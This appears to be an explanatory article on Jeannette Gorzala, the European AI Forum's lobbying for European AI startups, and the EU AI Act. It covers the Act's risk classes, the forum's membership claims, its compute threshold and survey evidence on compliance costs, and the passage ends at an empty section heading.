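# Jeannette Gorzala and the European AI Forum: representing European AI companies on the EU AI Act

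## The European AI Forum, Gorzala's role and the law they addressed

The European AI Forum (EAIF) is a federation of national AI associations based in Brussels. It lobbies the EU institutions for European AI companies, especially startups and smaller firms. Much of that work concerns the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Jeannette Gorzala, an Austrian business lawyer, became a vice-president of the forum when the associations formally founded it in 2023, and took part publicly in the debate over the law.

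### The AI Act and its original timetable

The Act regulates AI systems mostly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The top level covers illegal practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The many remaining systems face almost no new obligations.

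An AI system can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. A system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam scoring and credit decisions. CV-sorting software sold by a five-person company is therefore in the same high-risk class as AI for surgical robots.

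Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. Before the first sale, it must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and robust. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For an SME (a company with under 250 staff, and turnover up to €50 million or a balance sheet up to €43 million), the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

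The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Their providers must document the model and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. It presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Few startups train models on that scale, but many build on someone else's model and depend on the documentation its provider gives them.

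Legislators spread the start of these rules over three years:

| Date | What was to apply under the original Act |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty to ensure AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |

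The AI Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and Parliament approved in June 2026, later reopened this schedule.

Small providers depend heavily on technical standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not specify how to measure it. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards, which are supposed to fill that gap. Once the Commission has officially referenced a standard, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Without a standard, the company has to interpret the law itself and be ready to defend its interpretation, which is easier with a legal department. For some biometric systems, a provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards,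 and must otherwise go to an outside assessor. In March 2025 the standards were still "far from ready", according to the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025).

The other aid is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests a system with guidance from an authority. The original Act required every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2026 and gave SMEs priority access, generally free of charge. A participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes.

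### From a conference series to a lobby

The forum began before the Act, as a conference in June 2020 on the last day of Croatia's presidency of the Council of the EU, according to the French AI news outlet ActuIA. The presidency changes hands every six months, and the organisers planned a conference for each handover. ActuIA credits three associations with the idea: CroAI in Croatia, Hub France IA in France and KI Bundesverband, the German AI Association. But KI Bundesverband calls itself "the initiator" on its *European Policy* page, while the Netherlands AI Coalition counts itself among several initiators.

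Nine associations stood behind the forum when it became a formal body. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *European AI Forum* programme for the seventh conference lists them:

- AI4SI (Slovenia)
- AI Austria
- AI Poland
- AI Cluster Bulgaria
- CroAI (Croatia)
- Hub France IA
- KI Bundesverband (Germany)
- the Netherlands AI Coalition
- the Artificial Intelligence Association of Lithuania

Gorzala, there for AI Austria, moderated that conference together with Daniel Abbou, the managing director of KI Bundesverband.

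The Forum launched in Brussels on 22 May 2023. The startup news site Sifted reported the launch in *European AI startups have a new lobbying group in Brussels* (2023) and noted that talks on the AI Act were entering their "crunch period". The Forum is an AISBL, an international non-profit association under Belgian law, and b2match's *European AI Forum* profile describes it as free of ties to any party or public institution. Abbou became president, and Gorzala and Marloes Pomp, a working-group chair at the Netherlands AI Coalition, became vice-presidents. Pomp's job at the Dutch coalition already included strengthening its connection with Brussels.

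In August 2025, the forum announced new members and listed ten full members (European AI Forum, 2025). Czech and Swedish organisations had joined, the Digital Poland Foundation was the Polish member, and Slovenia's AI4SI was no longer listed. The forum also had three associated members from outside the EU, in Albania, Georgia and Serbia. Slovenia returned in June 2026 through a different association, SLOAI.

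### Whom the forum can claim to represent

Companies belong to the forum only through national associations. A startup in Zagreb, for example, belongs to CroAI, which is a member of the forum. The large membership figures in the forum's publicity are therefore combined totals for these associations, which admit different kinds of members.

The Netherlands AI Coalition put the total at more than 2,000 members, "including SMEs, large companies, organizations and individual experts". Other descriptions apply a similar number to a narrower group. WomenTech Network's 2024 interview, *Jeannette Gorzala, Vice President at European AI Forum*, introduces her as representing "more than 2,000 AI entrepreneurs". The figure also appears as "more than 2,000 AI companies", and the May–June 2025 *EAIF newsletter* gives it as "over 2,200 AI startups across 12 countries". These descriptions conflict. If a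 total of just over 2,000 includes large companies and individual experts, it must include fewer startups than that. None of the statements includes a breakdown.

The later growth is also odd. In August 2025 the forum claimed over 2,000 "AI innovators" in ten full and three associated member organisations. In the October 2025 *EAIF newsletter*, it claimed over 3,000 members, again across thirteen associations. With no additional association to account for the increase, either the existing ones grew by half in about two months or, more plausibly, the forum updated an old round number. In the June 2026 *EAIF newsletter*, it applied the figure of over 3,000 to "companies, startups, research institutions, and AI experts".

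The figure for KI Bundesverband is firmer. In November 2025 it reported having over 580 AI companies as members, close to a fifth of the forum's total. AI Sweden is a national centre for applied AI with more than 160 partners, rather than a company association, so adding the two figures together gives little information about startups.

In August 2025 the forum had full members in ten EU countries, including Germany, France, Poland and the Netherlands, but none in Italy or Spain. The Commission evidently thought the forum worth hearing, since it gave it a place on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of 174 experts and organisations chosen from more than 700 applicants. The German, Lithuanian and Czech associations also received places.

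The counts don't show how many of the 3,000 are startups, or how many of those startups build anything that the Act would class as high-risk. They also don't measure agreement, which is a practical problem because the total includes corporates, and small and large companies can want different things from the same law. In March 2025 the forum publicised a finding that large players dominate the writing of AI standards while SMEs lack the resources to take part.

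### How a position gets made

In October 2025 the forum presented a series of position papers as the "collective voice of Europe's AI community". It did not explain how thirteen associations had arrived at them. Two press releases from the following month provide rare information about how the papers were drafted.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the package that contained the AI Omnibus. The German association responded the same day with KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025). A day later came the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025). The headline is a translation, and so is most of the text. Even the word "today's", for a draft published the day before, survived the move. The differences lie mainly in who speaks:

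| Passage | KI Bundesverband, 19 November | European AI Forum, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is a clear signal and takes up many earlier proposals | Quotation from Robert Kilian, a board member | The forum's own running text |
| Relief for small mid-caps (firms just above SME size) matters for fast-growing companies | Quotation from Kilian | Quotation from Abbou |
| Later deadlines answer a long-standing demand | Abbou, naming KI Bundesverband and numerous startups | Abbou, naming numerous startups only |
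| Whose demands the draft reflects | KI Bundesverband's | Those of "the AI Federal Association" |
| Warning that little time remains before August 2026 | No counterpart | A new paragraph |

"AI Federal Association" is a literal translation of KI Bundesverband, and no body of that name represents Europe. Whoever adapted the German text left this one reference unchanged. Abbou is managing director of the German association in the first release and president of the forum in the second. Kilian also links the two bodies, since the forum calls him "our board member" in its March newsletter.

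This is easy to overstate, because federations with small staffs often borrow drafts from their larger members. The forum had also issued a position on the simplification package on 14 October, so the other associations may have settled the substance weeks earlier, and it added the paragraph about timing itself. Still, a German text became the European one within a day, and the forum's claim to speak from "the practical experience of many European companies" began as Kilian's description of studies that the German association had cited as its own.

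Other papers name both KI Bundesverband and the forum, including their joint feedback in spring 2025 on the Commission's Apply AI strategy for wider use of the technology. French influence works in a similar way. In November 2025 KI Bundesverband and Hub France IA signed an agreement to take common positions on rules such as the AI Act, according to that month's *EAIF newsletter*. The forum's views on the Act therefore most likely start with the German association. There is much less evidence of views coming from Vilnius or Sofia.

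### Gorzala's posts and the end of her vice-presidency

Gorzala came to the forum through AI Austria, where she was Chief Policy Officer. UNLEASH's *Jeannette Gorzala*, a conference speaker profile from October 2024, lists that post alongside her vice-presidency and her role as deputy chair of the AI Advisory Board to the Austrian government. By then she had more than 15 years' experience in corporate, merger and digital law, and had earlier worked for international law firms and investment banks.

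According to European Forum Alpbach's *Jeannette Gorzala* page, she also founded the law firm go_legal and Act.AI.Now, which helps organisations build AI know-how and governance, and has advised Fortune 500 companies and public institutions. UNLEASH reports that she regularly advises clients on preparing for the AI Act.

She was speaking for companies about a law while selling companies help with it. A call for simpler rules would run against her commercial interest, because they would presumably mean less work for an AI Act lawyer, but a call for more training would favour it, particularly since the original Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff. Her practice also gave her regular contact with firms trying to comply, which many lobbyists lack, although a client list that includes Fortune 500 companies is not representative of European startups. She was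 also advising a government on AI policy through her seat on the advisory board. Her speaker profiles openly mention all of these roles.

It is less clear when Gorzala stopped being vice-president. The UNLEASH profile still gives her that title in October 2024. In March 2025 the forum named Piotr Mieczkowski and Pomp as the vice-presidents on a delegation to Brussels, but Gorzala may still have held the post and not travelled. The *EAIF newsletter* of July 2025, which covers events up to 27 August, is better evidence. It announces a newly elected executive board with Abbou as president, Mieczkowski and Chloé Plédel of Hub France IA as vice-presidents, and Kaloyan Ratchev of AI Bulgaria as treasurer. Neither Gorzala nor Pomp is listed.

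Her vice-presidency had therefore almost certainly ended by late August 2025, probably after October 2024. The October date is less certain because speaker profiles tend to be out of date. No source gives the exact day or a reason. The sources don't rule out that she held another seat, since the b2match profile lists an executive board member in Vienna without giving a name. SwissCognitive's later profile, *Jeannette Gorzala*, mentions her companies, the Austrian board, and working groups of the EU AI Office (the Commission's AI unit), but no post at the forum. The forum's papers on the Digital Omnibus date from autumn 2025, after her time as vice-president.

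## Gorzala's public case for European AI companies

The fullest record of what Gorzala argued as vice-president is *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence*, her interview with Schrack Seconet, which makes fire alarms and security systems in Vienna. The interview has no date, but the interviewer mentions that the EU had "just recently" agreed on the AI Act, which suggests the weeks after the political deal of December 2023.

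She also spoke at an event in the Austrian Parliament on 16 April 2024 about AI in Austrian business. The transcript, *KI-Anwendungen in Österreichs Wirtschaft* (Austrian Parliament, 2024), lists her as a lawyer and the founder of Act.AI.Now, with no mention of the European AI Forum, so her remarks are evidence of her own views and not the forum's.

### Why she said regulation was not the obstacle

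The interviewer asked whether regulation could hinder AI innovation in Europe. "Regulation is not the obstacle," Gorzala replied. She argued that Europe had produced no major company in generative AI (systems that create text, images or other content) even before the Act existed. In her view, Europe had been held back because it had recognised the trend too late, had invested too little and was losing its talent to the United States.

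She repeated in Parliament that the Act could not be what was stopping innovation because it did not yet apply, and remarked that she had this discussion fairly often. This time she said more about the causes, arguing that researchers leave because Europe does not support them properly and has no open culture of failure, and that too little money goes into infrastructure and startups.

Gorzala is right that the Act cannot have caused a gap that opened before anyone proposed it. But the interviewer had asked about the future, and her argument leaves open whether the Act will widen the gap once it applies. Ruling out the Act as a cause also doesn't establish the other causes, and Gorzala gave no figures for investment or emigration on either occasion.

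Uncertainty about a coming law can also put people off before the law applies. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, so founders and investors had more than two years to react to drafts. Isabell Claus, co-founder of the Viennese AI company thinkers.ai, had raised this problem in Parliament just before Gorzala spoke, asking who would dare to enter the market without knowing how risky a product was or would be in future. Gorzala's answer that the Act was not yet in force does not address this objection.

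Tristan Post, who teaches AI entrepreneurship at the Technical University of Munich, then described how the damage might come later. He said some companies no longer launch medical products in Europe because regulation has made it too expensive, and sell them in the United States instead. He had no figures either, but the comparison is close, since AI in medical devices can also fall under the Act's high-risk rules.

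Her premise that Europe had no major player also needs qualifying. In Parliament she named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral as the big model providers and called them "de facto an oligopoly". Mistral is a French company that started in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Its rise still supports her conclusion, because the prospect of the law had not stopped a European company from joining the leaders.

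### Her remedies

Rewriting the AI Act won't help much if Europe mainly lacks money and people, so Gorzala asked for measures outside the Act: support for startups, incentives for companies to move to Europe and easier immigration for qualified workers. In Parliament she also asked for computing power. Developers need large clusters of graphics processors to train models, and she said Europe had few of them and had spread them too widely.

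Gorzala advised against building a ChatGPT for Europe. She saw better chances in open-source models, in multimodal models (which combine text and images, for example) and in smaller models for particular industries, since finance has different needs from medicine or security. Post made a similar case in Parliament. European organisations hold data that outsiders cannot easily get, such as German-language medical data, and he thought it made more sense to build models in such areas than to fund a general "Bavarian GPT" that would probably never reach the market.

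The multimodal idea was already late, because the largest companies were working on such models too. Google announced its multimodal Gemini models in December 2023, the month of the political deal on the Act. Specialised models were a better choice for companies with smaller budgets. However, all three industries she named include uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, many medical devices and some biometric systems. A startup that followed her advice could therefore face heavier duties than one that built a general chatbot, which makes the cost of complying with the Act harder to dismiss than her diagnosis implies.

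Gorzala told Schrack Seconet that the Act creates a single market for AI "with equal rules for everyone" and so brings significant relief to developers and businesses that use AI. A single EU regulation spares companies from following 27 national AI laws, but they must still comply with the other EU laws that apply to their products. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews with organisations, reports particular difficulties where the Act applies alongside the rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. SMEs often struggled to work out which rules applied to them and how to show that they complied with all of them. Post pointed out that compliance costs also differ between companies under the same rules, because large companies have large legal departments.

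In her talk to Parliament about the media, Gorzala said that the AI Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content were full of exceptions and left both consumers and the industry confused. But she defended the decision to legislate, arguing that Europe had tried voluntary ethics guidelines and people had still suffered serious harm from AI because not everyone follows such guidelines.

When an audience member asked how small firms without legal expertise were supposed to cope, Gorzala praised the AI service desk at RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and said that authorities had to start work and give guidance quickly. She treated the burden on small firms as an implementation problem and did not ask for lighter duties.

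That made her case depend on governments meeting their deadlines. Euronews (2025) reported that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to designate authorities, according to Hanane Taidi, head of the TIC Council, which represents the companies that assess compliance. Until a country has such an authority, it cannot register the outside assessors that some high-risk systems need.

### Sandboxes and biometric surveillance

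Gorzala told Schrack Seconet that people often overlook that the Act also creates room to experiment. She pointed to the regulatory sandboxes for startups and SMEs, the exemption for research, and the option to test high-risk systems under real conditions with safeguards.

These provisions help most before a product is on sale. The research exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research, as well as work on a product before it reaches the market, but not the product itself. A company can use a sandbox only if its member state has set one up. According to an Austrian parliamentary question, Austria still had no authority responsible for the sandbox due by 2 August 2026. The forum later made its own proposal for sandboxes.

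Gorzala was also satisfied with the compromise on biometric surveillance, which she called one of the hardest points of the negotiations. She thought it protected fundamental rights without completely banning the technology for the security sector. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a short German guide to the law, lists real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces among the prohibited practices. Police may still use such systems to look for missing persons, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

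Gorzala accurately described the ban as partial. She thought the balance was "appropriate" but did not argue the point further, and the answer depends on how much weight one gives to policing and to privacy. The issue had little to do with most of the companies she represented, although it would have interested a security firm's customers.

### Her criticism of the computing threshold

Gorzala's clearest criticism of the deal was that it used computing power to decide which general-purpose AI models carry systemic risk. She said the threshold of 10^25 operations was "easy to circumvent", but did not explain how. She liked the duties to document these models and pass information on, because scientists still knew too little about them and the providers were not very transparent.

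A common rule of thumb shows what she may have had in mind:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

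For a model with 70 billion parameters, the result depends on how much text the developer uses:

| Training text | Calculation | Operations | Systemic risk presumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 30 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) | 1.26 × 10^25 | Yes |

A model of this size crosses the threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens. A developer could stop at 23 trillion and stay below it, with a model that would hardly differ from one trained on 24 trillion. Better data and training methods can also make a model more capable without more computing. Some models also improve their answers by computing more when someone uses them, which does not count as training.

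Articles 51 and 52 of the Act address this. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. The criteria include test results and the number of business users. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes. Gorzala seems to have expected something like this, since she added that further legal acts would follow.

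A company can therefore easily keep a model under the threshold, but it is harder to be sure that the model will stay out of the category. Some of the weakness she saw remains, because the threshold applies automatically, while the Commission has to gather evidence and make a decision before it can designate a model below it.

The criticism was mostly about whether the law would catch the right models, but it also matters for open-source developers, whom Gorzala wanted Europe to encourage. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from much of the required documentation unless the model has systemic risk. In the example above, the developer of an open model could lose that exemption by doubling the training text.

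### The German association's warning and Abbou's verdict

The forum's German member, KI Bundesverband, had made a much harsher case a few months before the deal. It published *The EU AI Act* (2023) in July, as Parliament, the Council and the Commission were starting to negotiate the final text. In the foreword, Jörg Bienert, then the association's president, warned that the law might cover almost any kind of advanced software and no longer concentrate on real risks. In the paper, the association complained that all three institutions had defined AI too broadly, and asked them to exclude things such as rule-based spreadsheets.

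Like Gorzala, Bienert started from the fact that American and Chinese companies were already ahead, but he drew the opposite lesson. He argued that strict rules introduced after the big companies had secured their lead would protect it. Those companies could cope with any regulation and would even ask for more, since it would keep competitors out. Both arguments can be right, because Gorzala's is about how Europe fell behind and Bienert's is about whether it can catch up. Bienert's is more relevant to a startup deciding whether to build a product, but it was a prediction, and he offered little evidence for it.

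Gorzala gave no examples in her interview, but the association had some. Retorio, which sells video-based staff training, feared that a course on compliance obligations could count as high-risk. Alexander Thamm GmbH was developing a sensor system to help robots detect people in warehouses and care facilities, and expected the Act to add significant cost and complexity. These were the companies' own predictions about a draft, so they are better evidence of what worried the companies than of what the law would cost.

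The association's members also had different interests. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of large language models, objected that Parliament's draft put too much responsibility on those who build models. Super.ai, which used other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, worried about whether it could still use a model if the provider failed to comply, and who would be liable. Gorzala praised the duties to pass on information, which partly address the concerns of companies like super.ai but add work for companies like Aleph Alpha.

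The association also wanted measures besides sandboxes that it said had "greater potential" to support startups and SMEs. It asked lawmakers to narrow the list of high-risk uses and make the duties more proportionate to a company's size. Gorzala asked for neither in her interview. She called the EU a trailblazer and said that others were already embracing its approach, citing the American AI Bill of Rights. That document was weak support for her claim because it was not binding and the White House had published it in October 2022, more than a year before the deal.

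Timing explains part of the contrast. In July 2023 the association was trying to change a draft. By the time of Gorzala's interview, negotiators had settled the main points and dealt with some of the association's complaints. The final Act, for example, is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. But the difference in tone is too large for timing alone to explain. The association described a threat to its members, while Gorzala described a workable law and said Europe had neglected other things.

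The view of Daniel Abbou, the forum's president, was between the two. At a panel during Croatia's AI Weekend festival, after the Act had come into force in August 2024, the moderator asked him what he thought of it. "We are not happy, but it could have been worse," he replied, according to AI Weekend's *Balancing AI Progress and Regulation*. Abbou also ran the German association, so his answer suggests that its fears had eased but not disappeared. He was less positive than Gorzala had been in her interview, which suggests that she was not expressing a settled view of the forum.

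### Her later statements

Gorzala stayed active on the Act after 2024, but there is less evidence of what she argued. The SwissCognitive profile does not name her working groups at the EU AI Office or give her positions in them, so it does not show what she thought of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, is a tool for complying with the Act's rules on these models. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that it has basic requirements for all providers and further safety and security requirements for models with systemic risk. It keeps the two-level structure whose dividing line she had criticised.

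Gorzala was due to speak in Vienna on 21 October 2025 about what the Act means for applied research, according to the programme in FFG's *Wettbewerbsvorteil Regulierung* (2025). FFG, Austria's research funding agency, chose the workshop's title, which presented regulation as a competitive advantage and asked whether the Act could drive innovation. The programme contains only the title of Gorzala's own talk. Speaking in Parliament the year before, Claus had been sceptical of such hopes. She said she and her colleagues had expected the EU's data protection law to help sell their cybersecurity products, but it had never brought in a cent.

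Four weeks after the workshop, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. KI Bundesverband (2025) approved of the plan to link the new deadlines to the publication of technical standards. Searches found no statement by Gorzala on the delay or on the code of practice, though she may have made one. She had earlier wanted authorities to provide clarity quickly, which could be a reason either to give companies more time when that clarity came late or to press the authorities to meet the original dates.

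## The survey evidence on startups and compliance

The German association, KI Bundesverband, had survey evidence to support its July 2023 warning. Seven months earlier it had helped produce a survey of 113 AI companies, and it published the main figures on its website. According to the survey, up to half of the companies' AI systems would be high-risk, and about one company in six was considering giving up AI or moving it out of the EU.

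### Who ran the survey

The survey came from appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI. Andreas Liebl, its managing director, and his colleague Till Klein wrote the full report, *AI Act Impact Survey*, dated 12 December 2022. They distributed the questionnaire through KI Bundesverband, AI Austria, Hub France IA, AI Poland, AI Sweden and the Netherlands AI Coalition. Companies in those six countries answered between mid-October and mid-November. Fifteen venture capital firms filled in a separate questionnaire.

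Three later leaders of the European AI Forum, Daniel Abbou, Chloé Plédel and Piotr Mieczkowski, contributed to the survey, but the Forum did not formally exist until the following May and took no part under that name. Gorzala is not among the named contributors. Clemens Wasner represented AI Austria. ActuIA called AI Austria a co-initiator of the survey, but appliedAI lists itself as the only initiator and AI Austria as a contributor.

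Liebl tied the high-risk results to the "4th draft compromise text", which the Council was negotiating in autumn 2022, about a year before the political deal.

### What the companies and investors answered

| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Our main product would be high-risk | 33–50% | 37–57 of 113 companies |
| Our product is general-purpose AI | 45% | 50 of 112 companies |
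| The Act will slow development | 50% | 57 of 113 companies |
| We may stop developing AI or leave the EU | 16% | 18 of 113 companies |
| European startups will become less competitive | 73% | 11 of 15 investors |

Several of these figures are uncertain. The report's summary gives 16% as the share of companies thinking of leaving, but the main text gives "around 12%", or about 14 companies, and uses 16% for the share that expected the Act to have a positive effect on their business. Liebl and Klein may have confused the two. Or they may have used different totals, since companies could tick several boxes and gave 142 answers in all. Eighteen answers would be 16% of 113 companies and just under 13% of 142 answers. In either case, at least as many companies expected to benefit as were thinking of leaving.

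The summary also presents the 50% figure as a belief that the Act would slow innovation in Europe, but the question was about each company's own work. The questionnaire defined a "neutral impact" as one where the costs outweigh the benefits, so a company with mild doubts had no suitable answer to choose.

The cost question had a different problem, because the questionnaire gave the Commission's estimate just before asking it. For a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product, the estimate was €193,000 to €330,050 if the company had no quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling how it develops and checks products. Half of the 63 companies that answered named a sum between €160,000 and €330,000. People who have to guess an unfamiliar number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, so these answers add little to the Commission's estimate, although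 Liebl and Klein took them as agreement with it. One French company with four staff said it could not estimate the cost at all.

The investors also saw a prompt before they judged the effect on competitiveness. Their questionnaire included the finding that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and another 17% might be, though it listed benefits of the Act too, such as greater trust among users. With only 15 investors, one changed answer would move the result by almost seven percentage points.

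The companies were not a random sample either. They heard about the survey from associations that were lobbying on the Act, and those that felt threatened had more reason to reply. All of them stood to gain from lighter rules. About 35% had not looked into the Act before the survey, and appliedAI acknowledged that it could not tell how well the respondents understood it. A larger sample would not have fixed these problems. The report estimated that Europe, including Britain, had about 1,600 AI startups in 2019, so a random sample of 113 would have been a respectable size.

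The survey is more useful as a record of what companies found difficult. They rated data governance and risk management as the hardest requirements, and 76 of them wanted extra funding to comply. The survey also includes an interview with a healthcare startup developing software to predict dangerous pressure in the brain. The founder was seriously considering dropping high-risk work because of the Act. But the company was already struggling with two other laws. Certification under the existing medical device rules would cost it €300,000 to €400,000, and it had abandoned another project, on hospital blood supplies, because of data protection law.

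Of the survey's figures, the 45% for general-purpose AI is the least applicable to the final Act. The questionnaire counted any system with a widely usable function, such as speech recognition or translation, as general-purpose. The final Act puts its general-purpose duties on the providers of the underlying models, a much smaller group.

### How many systems are high-risk

The survey's most influential result was the contrast between its 33–50% and the Commission's 5–15%. Later classifications fall in between:

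| Source of estimate | Who classified | What they counted | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Commission | AI applications | 5–15% |
| Impact survey, 2022 | The companies | Main product of 113 companies | 33–50% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | appliedAI | 106 AI systems | At least 18% |
| appliedAI Institute, 2026 | AI model and human reviewers | Riskiest use by each of 559 startups | 25.4% |

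The 2023 figure appears in *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study of technical standards that puts the share of AI companies with high-risk systems at 10–20%, well below the survey's range.

The best available figure for the law as adopted comes from the appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* The study draws on public descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups. A language model sorted the uses into the Act's risk classes, and legal experts reviewed the results. Of the 559 startups that could be classified, it found 142 with at least one high-risk use, most often in areas such as health, transport and human resources.

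The institute is not independent of the survey, because Liebl was managing director of both appliedAI organisations in 2022. But its method removes the survey's largest weakness, that companies classified themselves. The share would fall to 23% if none of the 69 unclear startups were high-risk and rise to 34% if all were. The researchers also did not apply Article 6(3), which exempts some systems with a listed sensitive use when they pose no significant risk, so the true share is probably lower than their method suggests.

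The appliedAI Institute for Europe went too far in concluding that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups, because the institute counted startups, while the Commission estimated a share of applications. The institute classed a startup as high-risk if any of its uses was high-risk, and the average startup had about four uses. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one such use, high-risk uses would make up roughly 6% of the 2,451 total. The real share is higher if many startups had several, but it could still lie within the Commission's range. The share of applications is the right measure for judging the Commission's forecast, but the share of companies matters more to a founder, since a single high-risk product brings the full set of duties.

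In 2022 appliedAI cited the gap as a reason to narrow the criteria, which would bring the share closer to the Commission's forecast of 5–15%. A share above the forecast would mean higher total costs for companies and more work for authorities than planned, but it doesn't show that the extra systems are safe.

The survey had also predicted that investors would avoid high-risk startups. The institute found no sign of this. High-risk startups had raised €7.16 million on average, against €5.66 million for low-risk ones. However, the institute collected the funding data in July 2024, before the Act entered into force, and the totals include money raised years earlier, so they are weak evidence of how investors behave now.

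### Whether exemptions help companies that want to grow

appliedAI argued that exemptions for SMEs do not help startups, because startups intend to outgrow them. A company that ignores the rules while it is small will have to redo its work once it passes the size limit, so it has to plan for compliance from the start.

This is a good argument against exempting small companies from requirements that affect how they build a product. If a startup selling hiring software were exempt from checking its training data for bias, it might have to reconstruct records it never kept, or retrain its model, once it grew too large for the exemption. Large customers might demand full compliance long before then.

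It is a poor argument against help with costs. A company doesn't have to repay a reduced fee or a free place in a sandbox when it reaches 250 employees. Many startups never grow that large, and those that do can bear a cost more easily after their first large investment round than before it. The 76 companies that asked for funding evidently thought temporary help was worth having.

The adopted Act mostly offers help of this second kind. SMEs get simpler technical documentation, lower fees, training and priority access to sandboxes, but they face the same basic requirements for high-risk systems as everyone else. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the original Act allowed only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, to use a simplified quality management system. A startup could outgrow that limit almost at once, and the Commission later proposed extending this option to all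 SMEs.

The associations seem to have moved away from the argument. KI Bundesverband (2026) objected that the Act's clause on supporting innovation covered only SMEs and left out small mid-caps, which implies that the support is worth something to SMEs. The survey's remaining point is that a sharp size limit causes problems for companies close to it.

### How long standards take and what they cost

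By October 2025 the forum was claiming, more specifically, that companies would need at least 12 months to implement the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Its *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) refers to "previous studies" that "clearly indicate" this, but does not name them. The closest match is the study by Kilian and colleagues, published in March 2025.

The 23 organisations interviewed had between 5 and about 4,000 staff and included Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Most thought the August 2026 deadline impractical. They estimated that a company typically needs 12 months to comply with a single standard, even with outside help, but the European standards were likely to appear only six to eight months before the deadline. Some established companies were more confident, particularly those used to medical device rules.

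The study therefore supports the forum's number, but not the word "clearly". The interviewees' example was ISO/IEC 27001, an existing information security standard, and nobody had yet implemented the AI standards, which were unfinished. The minimum is also doubtful. *Making digital regulation work*, a post about the same study on the OECD's AI policy site, gives 6 to 12 months for one standard. However, the standards bodies were planning about 35 standards for the Act. Much of the work would overlap, so multiplying by 35 would overstate the time needed, but a company starting from nothing could well need more than a year.

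The study also came from people close to the forum. Kilian sits on the German association's board and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, where Dominik Ebel also works. Linda Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. The study recommended a delay of at least 12 months. The association had an obvious reason to want one, but CertifAI did not, because a testing company earns money when others have to comply.

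Kilian and colleagues reported compliance costs of €100,000 to €300,000 a year. The lower figure covered dedicated staff, in addition to 10–20% of management's time. A medical technology company expected certification alone to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated €200,000 to €300,000 a year. These were forecasts from a few companies, with no breakdown of how much they would have spent anyway under other laws.

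The figures grew as others repeated them. *Making digital regulation work* puts the minimum cost for SMEs at about €200,000 a year, twice the lower figure in the study. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by an association of large European companies, cites the same study for initial costs of €600,000. It lists staff at about €100,000, certification at over €200,000 and the 10–20% of management time. Staff and certification come to about €300,000. For management time to account for the rest, managers would have to cost between €1.5 million and €3 million a year, which would be unusual for a startup. Adding the €300,000 to the Commission's upper estimate of €319,000 gives a total closer to €600,000, but that estimate already includes the cost of assessing the product, so some costs would probably be counted twice.

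The forum wrote only that preparing a high-risk system for compliance could cost "tens of thousands of euros", which is less than any of these estimates and easier to defend.

### Broad support and practical complaints

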